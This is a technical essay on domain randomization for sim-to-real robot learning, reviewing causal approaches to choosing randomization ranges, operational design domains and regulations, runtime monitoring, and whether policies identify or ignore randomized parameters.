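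Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, produced this kind of false cue on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0, a large policy that follows written instructions, on demonstrations that paired camera viewpoint A with instruction C and viewpoint B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D from viewpoint A, it carried out C because it had learned to act on the viewpoint and disregard the instruction.

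They write u for the factors that determine the right action and v for the rest. A policy can learn a shortcut when the two are not independent in training, that is, when p(u, v) ≠ p(u)p(v). For two datasets that share no values of u or v, they prove that the strength of the link is

4 / (C + 4),

where 1 means that u and v predict each other perfectly and 0 means that they are independent. C adds up the variety of u and v within each dataset, measured as entropy in bits. With one viewpoint and one object position per dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four positions in each, C is 8 and the link is a third. More variety weakens the link but never removes it, whereas showing every position from every viewpoint does. A simulator that draws colour separately from friction makes them independent from the start, even with only two colours, although two colours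 would not prepare a policy for a third.

### When editing an image amounts to an intervention

Without a simulator, engineers can still edit the images they have, for example by changing their brightness. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, give a condition under which such an edit is equivalent to an intervention. They treat an image as the output of a process f with two inputs. One, h_d, contains features that depend on where or how someone took the picture. The other, h_y, contains features that depend on the correct answer. An edit, aug, simulates an intervention if

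aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y).

Intervention-augmentation equivariance requires that editing the finished picture give the same result as changing the nuisance factor before taking it. For example, a pixel's value is roughly the amount of light times the fraction the surface reflects, so doubling every pixel value has the same effect as doubling the light, provided that no pixel is already near its maximum. But moving a lamp also moves the shadows, which no uniform change to the pixels can reproduce, so the designer has to render the scene again.

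Ilse and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits turned by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, training on three of the angles and testing on the fourth. Ordinary training reached an average accuracy of 85.7%, and adding random rotations raised it to 95.9%. They rotated digits by up to 359°, and an upside-down 6 looks much like a 9, so their condition that rotation leaves a digit's shape unchanged can be useful even when it holds only approximately. When they applied all ten of their edits together, including flips and colour changes, accuracy fell to 70.5%, well below the 85.7% reached with no edits.

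They choose among edits by training a second network to guess which training set an edited image came from, then picking the edit that makes guessing hardest. This measures how well an edit hides the nuisance, but not whether it hides information the task needs. A completely black image would score best, so they limit the strength of each edit by hand.

It may not be necessary to find every nuisance feature. In an artificial problem with five nuisance features and five useful ones, adding noise to at least three of the nuisance features gave lower errors than adding none. This was sometimes true even when some of the useful features also received noise.

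### Bisimulation and two theorems

In *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to robot simulators. They consider changes to rendering, such as new textures or camera angles, and changes to the finished image, such as crops and shifts. Neither affects how objects move or what the robot is rewarded for. They argue that these changes don't need to look realistic, as long as training varies the same things that vary in the real world.

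Their theory uses bisimulation, a strict definition of equivalence between states. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same chance of leading to each group of bisimilar states. A red puck and a blue puck in the same place on the same table are bisimilar, even if their images look very different. Two pucks on surfaces with friction 0.2 and 0.4 are not, because a push of 0.3 sends the first 1.5 m and the second 0.75 m, and those distances earn different rewards.

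Since real states are rarely exactly equivalent, Mozifian and colleagues use a distance that measures how far two states s and t are from being bisimilar:

d(s, t) = max over actions a of [(1 − c)·|R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + c·W(P(s, a), P(t, a))].

R is the immediate reward, P is the distribution of next states, and W measures how far apart two such distributions are, using d as the distance between states. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Bisimilar states have a distance of zero.

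Theorem 1 applies when a state consists of variables X₁ to Xₙ whose relationship with the reward is linear with Gaussian noise. If training includes an intervention on every variable, the data are enough to determine which variables directly cause the reward. This follows from earlier work on invariant causal prediction by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen.

In Theorem 2, Mozifian and colleagues state that an intervention is valid, meaning that it improves generalization, if it leaves the task bisimilar to the original. Their proof starts from the principle that an intervention is valid unless it acts on the target variable itself, which here means the reward and whatever determines future rewards. They then use a result from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) by Amy Zhang and colleagues. In a family of tasks that differ only in how they look, the direct and indirect causes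 of the reward are exactly the features needed to sort states into the fewest bisimilar groups. An intervention that preserves bisimilarity therefore does not act on those causes.

### The added objective and the robot arm

Randomizing backgrounds gives a network examples of what to ignore, but the network may still memorize each background separately. Mozifian and colleagues' method, IBIT, therefore adds an objective that rewards invariance directly.

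1. The simulator renders the task with random background colours and random table colours and textures. The program also crops and shifts the images.
2. An encoder network turns each image into a short list of numbers, z.
3. Two more networks learn to predict the reward and the next z.
4. The program picks random pairs of images and adjusts the encoder so that the distance between their codes matches the predicted difference in their rewards and futures.
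5. The policy learns from z with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

Two images of the arm in the same pose should end up with nearly the same code, because the background has no effect on reward or movement. A second version, IBIT-REx, also penalizes prediction errors that differ between scenes. If eᵢ is the error in scene i, it minimizes

β·Var(e₁, …, eₘ) + Σ eᵢ,

where a larger β puts more weight on making the errors equal.

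On a real seven-joint arm that had to touch a target, IBIT succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and IBIT-REx in 7. DrQ, which used the same kinds of variation without the added objective, succeeded in 5. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good, a gap of at least three successes would appear roughly a quarter of the time. The team tested only the best policy from each method, so the trials do not show how much the results vary between training runs.

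The simulated tests are stronger evidence for the objective because they include ten training runs per method. Mozifian and colleagues report that policies trained without the objective did well in the scenes they had seen and failed in new ones, while both versions of IBIT usually generalized. Every method struggled to open a window. The team chose separate settings for each task and found the results sensitive to that choice.

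All three policies tested on the real arm had trained with unrealistic colours. Their successes show that such colours can be good enough for a reaching task, as Tobin's detector showed for finding objects. But no policy trained on realistic scenes, so we can't tell from this experiment whether realism would have helped.

### How far the theorems reach

Few robot tasks meet the conditions of Theorem 1. Even the one-push puck has a reward of −(u/μ − 1)², which is not linear in the push or the friction. An intervention on every variable would have to include variables that the designer never thought of. The theorem also covers only picking causes from a given list of variables, whereas a robot with a camera receives pixels and has to extract the variables first.

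The proof of Theorem 2 supports a weaker conclusion than the theorem states. It shows that if an intervention leaves the task bisimilar, the best action in every situation stays the same, so an ideal policy loses nothing. It does not show that training with the intervention helps. For example, randomizing the colour of a screw inside the robot's casing meets the condition but cannot improve anything. Tobin's random image noise also made almost no difference, and Mozifian and colleagues warn in their introduction that varying irrelevant factors can make performance on the real robot worse. The theorem is therefore more useful for checking that a change is harmless in principle than for predicting better transfer.

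Friction is the bigger difficulty. The paper gives "an extreme friction coefficient never seen in the family of real tasks" as an example of a useful but unrealistic intervention. But friction changes how objects move, so a task with different friction is not bisimilar to the original, and Theorem 2 does not cover it. Widening the friction range also changed the best push in the puck task, which no range of colours could do.

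*Isaac Lab* (2025), a paper on a robot simulator, contains the same confusion. It states that policies become invariant to parameters randomized over broad ranges, including friction and mass. For friction, this is true at best of a robot that tolerates variation in friction, like the one with a single push. A robot that uses a test push to identify friction isn't invariant to it.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) contradicts the claim that realism is unnecessary, warning that implausible or inconsistent combinations of parameters can teach "the wrong invariances". In the example of the two tables, if blue tables are slippery wherever the robot will work, drawing colour and friction independently trains the robot to ignore colour even though it predicts friction. Each range could be realistic on its own, but the simulator would have combined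 them wrongly.

Step 7 of Jakobi's method fills the gap that Theorem 2 leaves, because it requires the controller to cope with variation in features like friction rather than ignore those features. It also ties the width of the range to the simulator's errors, though Jakobi gives no formula. *Autonomous Obstacle Removal for Excavators through Policy Learning with Particle Simulation* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of variation matters. It reports simulated tests of an excavator trained with one group of ranges removed at a time. Success fell below 70% when either soil or obstacle properties were not varied, and to about 80% when cameras were not varied. The size of each drop depends partly on how much the tests varied soil, obstacles and cameras, so the order might differ on a real building site.

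Policies can also come to tolerate varying friction without being trained on a range of frictions. In *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, Stanton evolved simulated four-legged robots to climb over a wall, adding random noise to the weights of some of their networks. When Stanton then randomized the friction, the robots evolved with noisy weights performed about as well as before, while those evolved without noise performed significantly worse. Like Pinto's adversary, this result shows that a list of randomization ranges can understate the variation a policy tolerates.

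### Finding invariances without naming the nuisance

All of this requires a person to specify which variables are nuisances. Invariant causal prediction, the method behind Theorem 1, tries to infer this from data. It tests whether each subset of the variables has the same relationship with the target in every environment, then keeps the variables common to all the subsets that pass. Peng's puck task has 95 parameters, so there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ subsets to test.

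Invariant risk minimization, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019, works directly on images. It searches for features for which the same predictor is best in every training environment. Ilse and colleagues compared it with plain randomization on the task of telling low digits from high ones in coloured images. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test set. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could reach 75% accuracy at best.

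| Training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.9% |
| Random hue and position | 74.1% |

An engineer who already knows that colour is a nuisance does better to randomize it than to have an algorithm discover this. The algorithm is meant for cases where nobody knows which features are nuisances, but it has serious limits. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that even in a simple linear setting it can fail unless there are more training environments than misleading features. In nonlinear settings, a network can meet the algorithm's condition on the training environments and still rely on misleading features when test conditions differ enough from those in training. The first problem is less serious for robot simulators, which can generate as many environments as an engineer wants,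 but they are still subject to the second.

A related line of work divides an image's features into content and style. For sim-to-real transfer, the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts object poses and joint angles as content, and textures and lighting as style. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions about the images and the edits, a network trained to give two edited versions of an image the same code can separate content from style. They define content as whatever the edits leave unchanged. Table height is therefore content if the simulator never varies it, and a shadow is style if the simulator randomizes it, even when the robot needs that shadow to judge distance. The proof shows that a network can learn the division implied by the designer's edits, but not that this division suits the task.

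### Choosing parameters by their effects

An engineer can test whether a variable matters to a task by changing it in a simulator, rather than relying on a designer's judgment. *Causal Reasoning in Simulation for Structure and Transfer Learning* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called CREST. A program draws a random scene, finds a movement that solves the task there, changes a single variable and repeats the same movement. If the movement now fails, the variable is relevant; otherwise, the program leaves it out of the policy's inputs. Training then randomizes only the relevant variables.

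In one task, the robot had to place one of ten blocks on another. The blocks' positions, angles, heights and colours were described by 70 variables, of which CREST kept five: two coordinates for each of the two blocks involved, and the height of the lower one. Lee and colleagues then trained policies in a rough simulator with half of all possible colours, and tested them in a more detailed simulator with either the same colours or the other half. The first two columns of results count trained policies that worked without further training. The last column counts attempts on a real robot in a separate test.

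| Policy's inputs | Same colours | Other colours | Real block stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 variables | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Five relevant variables | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| The same five, with a separate small network for each part of the movement | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The first row shows that randomizing a nuisance variable may not teach a policy to ignore it. Those policies had trained with many different colours, and colour had no bearing on the task, yet none of them worked with colours from outside the range. They had learned to handle only the colours they saw. Removing colour from the inputs solves this completely, but only because the robot received a list of variables. A policy that works from camera images can't simply drop colour. CREST also changes one variable at a time, so it can miss a variable that matters only in combination with another.

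In *What Went Wrong?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use cause and effect to decide which physical parameters to adjust. Their method, COMPASS, compares simulated and real runs of an air hockey shot in which one puck must hit another. It learns a graph of which of 64 simulator parameters influence the mismatch, stops varying the parameters that don't, and adjusts the rest to reduce the mismatch. On the real table, policies trained in the adjusted simulator succeeded in 80% of shots, compared with 39% for an earlier calibration method and 0% for the original simulator. With a stronger fan under the table, the success rates were 75%, 47% and 20%, but they varied so much between the five policies per method that COMPASS's lead over the earlier method could be chance.

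COMPASS varies parameters to find the best single setting, and the policy then trains on that setting alone. So the graph guides measurement more than it specifies what the policy should tolerate. The graph also depends on the particular shot. Only the right wall of the table's four has an arrow for damping, because the pucks almost never hit the others hard. If the robot learned to bounce shots off the left wall, the graph would have to change.

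COMPASS holds constant whatever has no effect on how the pucks move, while Mozifian's rule is to randomize whatever has no effect on the task. The two rules are compatible because they deal with different errors. The air hockey policy received the pucks' positions as numbers, so their colour could not affect its actions. A policy that uses a camera needs to be trained on varied colours, even though colour has no effect on how the pucks move.

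Much of the related work from 2025 and 2026 uses causal ideas to improve or transfer existing models, and does not address how to choose randomization ranges. *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) transfers a causal graph from a simulator to a real robot and re-estimates only its probabilities. Chen, Zhang and colleagues train a policy with random subsets of its image features switched off, then keep the subset of features that works best (*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, 2025). In a simulated task where distracting cubes disappeared after training, this method worked about as well as domain randomization and needed no extra demonstrations.

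D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, come closer to choosing what to randomize. They show a trained policy pairs of images of the same situation, one clean and one with a nuisance such as a new shadow. For each pair they measure action drift, the distance between the policy's two actions. A policy that ignores the nuisance has a drift of zero. They pick 20 to 30 examples that cover different kinds of drift and train the policy further on those, with the original actions as the correct answers. In simulation, this made the policies substantially more robust than training on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

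Their tests before the repair show why randomizing a standard list of nuisances would be inefficient. On clean images, a policy that passed a cube between two arms succeeded 96% of the time, and one that stacked cubes succeeded 90%. New table and background appearances cut the passing policy's success rate to 9%, but the stacking policy's only to 71%. Distracting objects cut the passing policy's rate to 33% and the stacking policy's to zero. Both policies used the same network design, so an engineer could not have predicted from the design alone which nuisance to randomize first.

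## The case for writing the ranges down as operating conditions

People who buy a robot, inspect it or work beside it will rarely see the configuration file that holds its training ranges. Safety engineers want a separate statement, which outsiders can read and check, of the conditions in which the machine should work. Under University of York guidance on self-driving vehicles, the vehicle must also detect when those conditions no longer hold and reach a safe state, for example by handing control to a driver. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe within the stated conditions may have to narrow them.

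This view leaves the choice of training ranges open, since a team can train on very wide ranges and promise performance only on much narrower ones. The one-push puck robot that trained on friction from 0.2 to 0.4 settled on a push of 0.277. Its makers could promise that the puck will stop within 21 cm of the mark on any table with friction between 0.25 and 0.35. An inspector can test that promise but can't test the training range alone, because it includes no performance requirement.

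### Operational design domains

Engineers of automated vehicles call such a statement an operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from SAE J3016, a standard vocabulary for driving automation. The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) repeats the SAE definition of an ODD as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, place, time of day and the kinds of road or traffic present. Standardland's *ODD* gives as one example a vehicle that may drive only inside a defined area, in daylight, at up to 25 mph.

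In 2020, BSI published PAS 1883, a scheme for sorting these conditions. It contributed to the international standard ISO 34503, and BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) sorts the conditions into three groups. The last column of the table below adds rough equivalents for a warehouse robot.

| Group | On the road | In a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
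| Scenery | Road surface, junctions, signs, bridges | Floor surface, slopes, shelves |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light, data connection | Light, dust, wireless network |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, the vehicle itself | People, forklifts, the robot's own speed |

The ISO format calls for objective boundaries and lets developers include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another. A developer can therefore write "boxes over 5 kg on dry floors only", which two independent ranges cannot express.

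ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions at the site where the system will work, and from the current operational domain, meaning the conditions around it right now. Suppose a robot's ODD covers floors with friction down to 0.3, but the warehouse has a wet loading bay at 0.2. The bay is part of the target domain but lies outside the ODD. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything at a real site, so it calls for a fallback for when the system leaves its ODD.

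ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing and simulation, released OpenODD 1.0.0 on April 3, 2025, to make these statements readable by software (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in YAML, a plain-text format, and convert between the two. In principle, a program could then check whether every declared condition falls inside a training range. People would still need to use the terms in the same way. At an ASAM seminar covered by ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International (2026), Volkswagen's Andreas Richter said the industry is not always clear about the terms "ODD", "taxonomy", "service area" and "scenarios".

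### What regulators ask for in late 2026

In June 2026, the UN forum that sets vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to two treaties with different approval systems. The texts are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), had asked for public comment on the draft to help form the government's position.

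The proposal summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after sale. They also have to write a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

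The regulations therefore make the ODD central without specifying how to describe one. In spring 2026, the working group listed an ODD taxonomy among the items that the first versions do not address (GlobalAutoRegs). A guidance document meant to help with interpretation covers both ODDs and the credibility of simulations, but its drafters were still revising it in September (GlobalAutoRegs).

A legal text in EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, allows drivers to stop paying attention only if the automated system can handle every situation reasonably expected within its operational design domain (ODD). Training maximizes average performance, which is a much weaker requirement. The French transport authority DGITM (2022) explains that French traffic rules also require the system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it expects them to lapse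 during a manoeuvre.

Aviation has more detailed guidance on machine learning. Rabe (2026) notes that DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, lacks explicit support for managing training data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has responded with guidance listing 72 objectives for approving systems based on machine learning. Rabe still finds no comprehensive solution that works across industries.

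### A humanoid's ranges, line by line

The UN rules cover road vehicles, but developers can use the same method for other machines. *Pro-HOI* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to pick up, carry and put down a box, and published the randomization ranges. The first column below lists those ranges. The other two give one possible translation into operating conditions and a way to check each condition on site.

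| Range in training | Operating condition | Check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Static friction 0.3 to 1.6 | Surfaces grip with a coefficient of at least 0.3 | Tilt a sample of the surface with a weight on it, which should not slide below 17° |
| Dynamic friction 0.3 to 1.2 | Surfaces still resist once something slides | Drag a weight steadily with a spring scale, which should show at least 0.3 of the weight |
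| Restitution (bounciness) 0 to 0.5 | No springy surfaces | Drop a test object from 1 m, which should rebound no more than 25 cm |
| Joint zero positions off by up to 0.01 radians | Joint sensors accurate to about 0.6° | Calibrate before each shift |
| Centre of mass off by up to 2.5 cm front to back, 5 cm sideways and vertically | No added equipment that shifts the balance further | Stand the robot on scales (this misses the vertical shift) |
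| Pushes that change speed by up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis and 0.2 m/s vertically | Nobody bumps into the robot harder than this | Motion sensors can record a bump, but only afterwards |
| Pushes that change rotation by up to 30° per second in roll and pitch, 45° in yaw | The same | The same |
| "Push duration" 1 to 3 s | Unclear | None |
| Box mass 0.5 to 2 times standard | Unknown in kilograms | Weigh the box, once someone has supplied the limit |

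A buyer would care most about the last row. Lin and colleagues do not give the standard mass, so a warehouse manager cannot tell from their table whether the robot may lift a 5 kg box. Adding that mass to the table would easily fix this.

The friction rows have a subtler fault, because they do not specify which surfaces they cover. A robot carrying a box needs grip between its feet and the floor and between its hands and the cardboard, and a site inspector would have to know whether the ranges apply to both. The "push duration" is also ambiguous. It may be the time between pushes, since the simulator applies a push as a change in velocity.

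Two rows describe the robot's own body rather than its workplace. ISO covers such internal conditions in an annex, separately from the ODD. The distinction is useful here because different people are responsible for each kind of condition. For example, a technician can recalibrate a joint, but only the site's owner can dry the floor.

### Conditions missing from the table

Lin and colleagues give no ranges for slopes, steps, lighting, or the size and shape of the box. Some of these conditions appear elsewhere in *Pro-HOI*. The team trained a detector for one particular box and scanned it with a phone to build a 3D model, so the robot is ready only for that box. When the robot drops the box, a program on a separate desktop computer predicts where it will land. That program needs a local network, which ISO would list under connectivity.

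*Push the Limit* comes closer to an operational design domain (ODD). The team trained its sprinting humanoid with bumps of up to 3.5 cm, command delays of up to 20 ms and slopes of up to 15%, a limit anyone could check with a spirit level. The team also writes that stairs would require sensors to perceive the surroundings, which in effect excludes stairs.

Independent ranges also don't specify which combinations of values can occur. If the simulator draws Lin and colleagues' two friction coefficients separately, dynamic friction exceeds static friction in about 35% of the simulated worlds. Static friction is normally higher on real surfaces, so unless the software corrects these draws, about a third of the training covers conditions that no site will have. Other combinations are realistic but difficult. At 5.5 m/s, the top speed in training, the sprinting humanoid recovered from all of the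 hardest training pushes, but at 6.5 m/s, where its joints have little strength in reserve, it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways pushes. A usable statement would therefore have to make the permitted push depend on speed, which the ISO format allows.

Conditions can also change while the robot is working. *Push the Limit* lists timing alongside its ranges. The simulator sets the body's mass once at startup, redraws other quantities at each reset, and applies pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, so no simulated robot's body mass changed during a run. Lin and colleagues give no timing for friction. If their simulator holds it fixed during an episode, a robot that walks from a dry aisle into a wet one encounters a change that was absent from training, even when the friction of both floors is within the range.

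Writing the limits down would expose some mismatches early. The sprinting humanoid was simulated at 70 kg, with its mass varied by 5 kg either way in training, but the version that ran the timed 100 m weighed 60 kg. *Push the Limit* does not make clear whether the team retrained the policy for the lighter robot. If they did not, a written lower limit of 65 kg would have revealed the mismatch before the run, although the robot averaged 7.14 m/s without any apparent trouble. Written limits can be too strict as well as too loose, and enforcing one that is too strict rules out conditions the robot can handle.

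### Checking conditions while the robot works

A runtime monitor compares current conditions with the ODD. ISO 34503 does not cover monitoring requirements for individual conditions, so developers have to design the monitor themselves and decide how long it may take to react.

Lin and colleagues' alarm for dropped boxes shows how much these details matter. While the robot should be holding the box, the alarm checks whether the box is inside a region 40 cm long, 20 cm wide and 40 cm high in front of the robot's body. It goes off if the box stays outside for ten readings, which take a quarter of a second at about 40 readings per second. A box that slips from the middle of the region takes 0.2 seconds to fall out of the bottom, so the alarm goes off 0.45 seconds after the slip. By then the box has fallen a metre, so the alarm sounds at about the moment it hits the floor.

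That is soon enough for the robot to recover the box, as the team intended, and in demonstrations it found the fallen box and grasped it again. But the alarm detects a failed task, not a breach of operating conditions, so it stays silent while the robot carries a box that is too heavy across a floor that is too slippery, as long as the box stays in place. Lin and colleagues also do not report how often the alarm missed a drop or went off without one, and anyone relying on it would need both figures.

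An example shows how the two errors trade off. Suppose a robot must stop when floor friction is below 0.2, and its friction readings have a standard deviation of 0.03. On an acceptable floor at 0.25, about 5% of readings fall below 0.2, causing roughly three needless stops a minute at one reading per second. On an unacceptable floor at 0.18, about 25% of readings are above 0.2 and fail to trigger a stop.

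Averaging ten readings nearly eliminates the false alarms and cuts the misses to about 2%, but by then the robot has walked on the slippery floor for ten seconds. Averaging also helps only if the errors are independent. If dirt on the sensor makes every reading 0.03 too high, the average on the slippery floor settles at 0.21 and the robot keeps walking.

The monitor also needs a safe fallback to trigger. A car can usually hand over to its driver or pull over and stop, but a humanoid on a slippery floor has no driver and will fall if its power is cut. It might have to set the box down, crouch and call for help, all on that same floor. The fallback therefore has to work outside the declared conditions, at least briefly, and the team needs to train and test it there.

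### Simulator parameters that match nothing on site

Roboticists can object that many simulator parameters have no real counterpart that an inspector could measure. Contact stiffness sets how strongly simulated surfaces push back when they press into each other, and designers often choose it to keep the simulation stable. Solver settings, such as how many iterations the simulator uses to compute contact forces, don't correspond to anything in a warehouse.

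Measured ranges can have the same problem even when a parameter has a physical name. When Tiboni and colleagues tested DROPO with the wrong torso mass, the range it fitted for another part's mass excluded the true value. If that range were copied into an ODD, it would rule out the robot it was fitted to.

Some parameters can be expressed as measurable quantities. The rebound test in the table measures restitution as a height, and the tilt test measures friction as an angle. Contact stiffness can be expressed as a depth. A foot that carries 350 newtons sinks 3.5 mm into a surface with a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, and an inspector can measure that depth on a carpet. A developer could then declare "floors that give by less than 4 mm" and leave the stiffness value in the training file.

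Solver settings have no such stand-in. They belong with the evidence that the simulation is credible and do not need a line in the ODD. Lin and colleagues trained in Isaac Lab and tested in MuJoCo, which calculates contacts differently. The robot still grasped the box in 97.9% of the tests that used positions from training, so the policy probably does not depend much on the quirks of one solver. The objection is right that nobody can translate a range file mechanically, but that is not a reason to leave the remaining conditions unwritten.

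### Why a trained range is not a tested one

A policy may still fail at values included in its training. For example, Zhang and colleagues' adversary made a humanoid policy fail every time while staying within the training limits.

Testing across a range is a separate job, and teams often do it for only some conditions. Lin and colleagues tested 5,756 simulated scenarios with different positions for the box and its destination. The robot grasped the box in 91.9% of these simulated attempts, or 99.9% when it could retry after a failure. They report no similar test across friction or box mass, the quantities in their range table.

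The real robot succeeded in 34 of 48 grasp attempts (71%). The team deliberately knocked the box away in several attempts, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair, but all of those were in one set of 28. The robot succeeded in 13 of the other 20. Lin and colleagues don't report the friction of the floor or the mass of the box in these trials, so we can't tell where the trials fall within the ranges, and they may all fall within a small part of them.

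A safety case would require far more. To claim with 95% confidence that a grasp fails less than once in 100 attempts, a team needs 299 consecutive successful attempts, and the claim covers only the mix of conditions tested. ISO asks developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover, and to test at and beyond its boundary. For the box-carrying robot, these boundary tests would start with the heaviest permitted box on the most slippery permitted floor.

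## Whether policies ignore a randomized parameter or identify it

A written operating condition sets the limits within which a robot should work, but doesn't specify how the robot handles variation within them. Roboticists give conflicting accounts of how it does so. Mozifian's team and the Isaac Lab paper treat randomization as training for invariance. If so, a policy trained across many frictions should hold no information about the current one. OpenAI's team thought its robot hand learned about each new environment while operating in it, in which case it should be possible to read the current friction from the policy's memory.

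Researchers can check for such a trace, but finding one doesn't show that the policy uses the parameter, because a network that stores an object's past motion may hold information about the object's weight without using it.

### Reading the hand's memory

The hand's policy is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. Akkaya and colleagues trained small separate networks to predict from those numbers whether a simulator parameter was above or below its average. The policy never received the parameter values. The tests were in simulation and used the ranges that ADR had reached by the end of training. For the Rubik's cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², the cube's size from 49 to 66 mm and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

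At the start of an episode, the guesses were barely better than the 50% expected by chance. Within seconds, accuracy rose above 80% for cube size but stayed between 50 and 60% for cube mass. Even the accuracy for mass may be misleadingly high. The reported average mass, 90 grams, is below the middle of the range, so if masses were drawn evenly across the range, as reported, always guessing "heavier than average" would be right 56% of the time.

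The mass range is much wider than the size range. The heaviest cube weighs over four times as much as the lightest, but the largest is only a third bigger than the smallest. The width of a range therefore doesn't determine what a policy stores. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that size matters more to the task, since a larger cube makes turning a face harder than a heavier one does. The policy for the plain block stored more about mass, perhaps because it tosses the block around. Another possible explanation is that size is easier to infer, because the policy's inputs include the positions of its fingertips and the cube.

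Akkaya and colleagues also used a network to predict which of eight equal bins contained the cube's size. The uncertainty of its prediction fell from 3 bits to about 2 in roughly five seconds, equivalent to narrowing eight possibilities to four. They interpret this as the policy storing only the information it needs, though the hand may also be unable to measure size more precisely.

On the block task, accuracy in classifying the block's size rose from 68% for the policy with the narrowest ADR ranges to 83% for the XL policy. But the XL policy had also trained for much longer, and wider ranges may include more extreme blocks that are easier to classify. A policy evidently does not need very wide ranges to start identifying randomized parameters. The block used to train the 2018 hand varied in size by only 5% either way, yet Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the policy's memory,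 after five seconds of handling, whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

Toy problems allow a cleaner test of whether relevance decides what a network remembers. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained networks with memory on simple mazes and a simulated mountain hike. In these problems they could calculate, or closely approximate, what a perfect observer would believe about the hidden state after each step. They then estimated the mutual information between the network's memory X and that belief Y,

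I(X; Y) = E[log( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )],

which is zero when the two are independent. As training went on, the memory held more information about variables that affected the right action and less about variables that did not. Nobody had labelled the variables for the network. These problems are far simpler than a robot hand, but the result makes the relevance explanation more believable.

### Wiping the memory and changing the world

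To test whether the policy uses its memory, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of 50 cube flips each. The average time per flip fell by about 1.6 seconds over a trial, to around 4 seconds. They averaged only the trials that reached all 50 flips. Trials in harder simulated environments tend to end early, so including them would have made the average time fall even if the policy learned nothing during the trial.

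After the 10th and 30th flips, they interfered in one of three ways.

- They wiped the memory and left the world alone. The next flip took longer, and the hand then sped up again. It hardly ever dropped the cube.
- They redrew all the randomized parameters and left the memory alone. The hand slowed down in the same way, but failed more often than after a wipe, presumably because it was still acting on outdated information.
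- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the hand never quite caught up with one that had started the trial with a broken joint.

Wiping the memory is the most convincing test because it changed nothing else. It also suggests that the 1.6 seconds overstates how much the hand learns, since the slowdown after a wipe was much smaller than the slowness at the start of a trial, when the cube lies in a random position and the hand doesn't yet have a good hold of it. The second test changed every parameter at once, so it can't show which one the hand had identified.

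### The same ranges with and without memory

Another approach is to train policies without memory and compare them with one that has it. Andrychowicz and colleagues did this with the 2018 hand, using its full set of randomization ranges. On the real hand, the policy with memory averaged 18.8 successes, while two memoryless policies averaged 4.7 and 4.6 and often got stuck until time ran out. When trained in simulation without randomization, policies with and without memory learned equally fast and equally well, so memory helped because of the randomization.

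That does not show that the policy identified friction or mass. Memory also helps with the noisy sensors and delayed commands included in the randomization, because a policy can average several noisy readings. The team also tested the three networks at different times on a robot that changes with wear.

Peng and colleagues made a similar comparison with their puck-pushing arm.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
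|---|---|---|
| LSTM memory | 91% | 25 of 28 |
| Last eight states and actions | 87% | 14 of 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 8 of 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomization | 51% | 0 of 10 |

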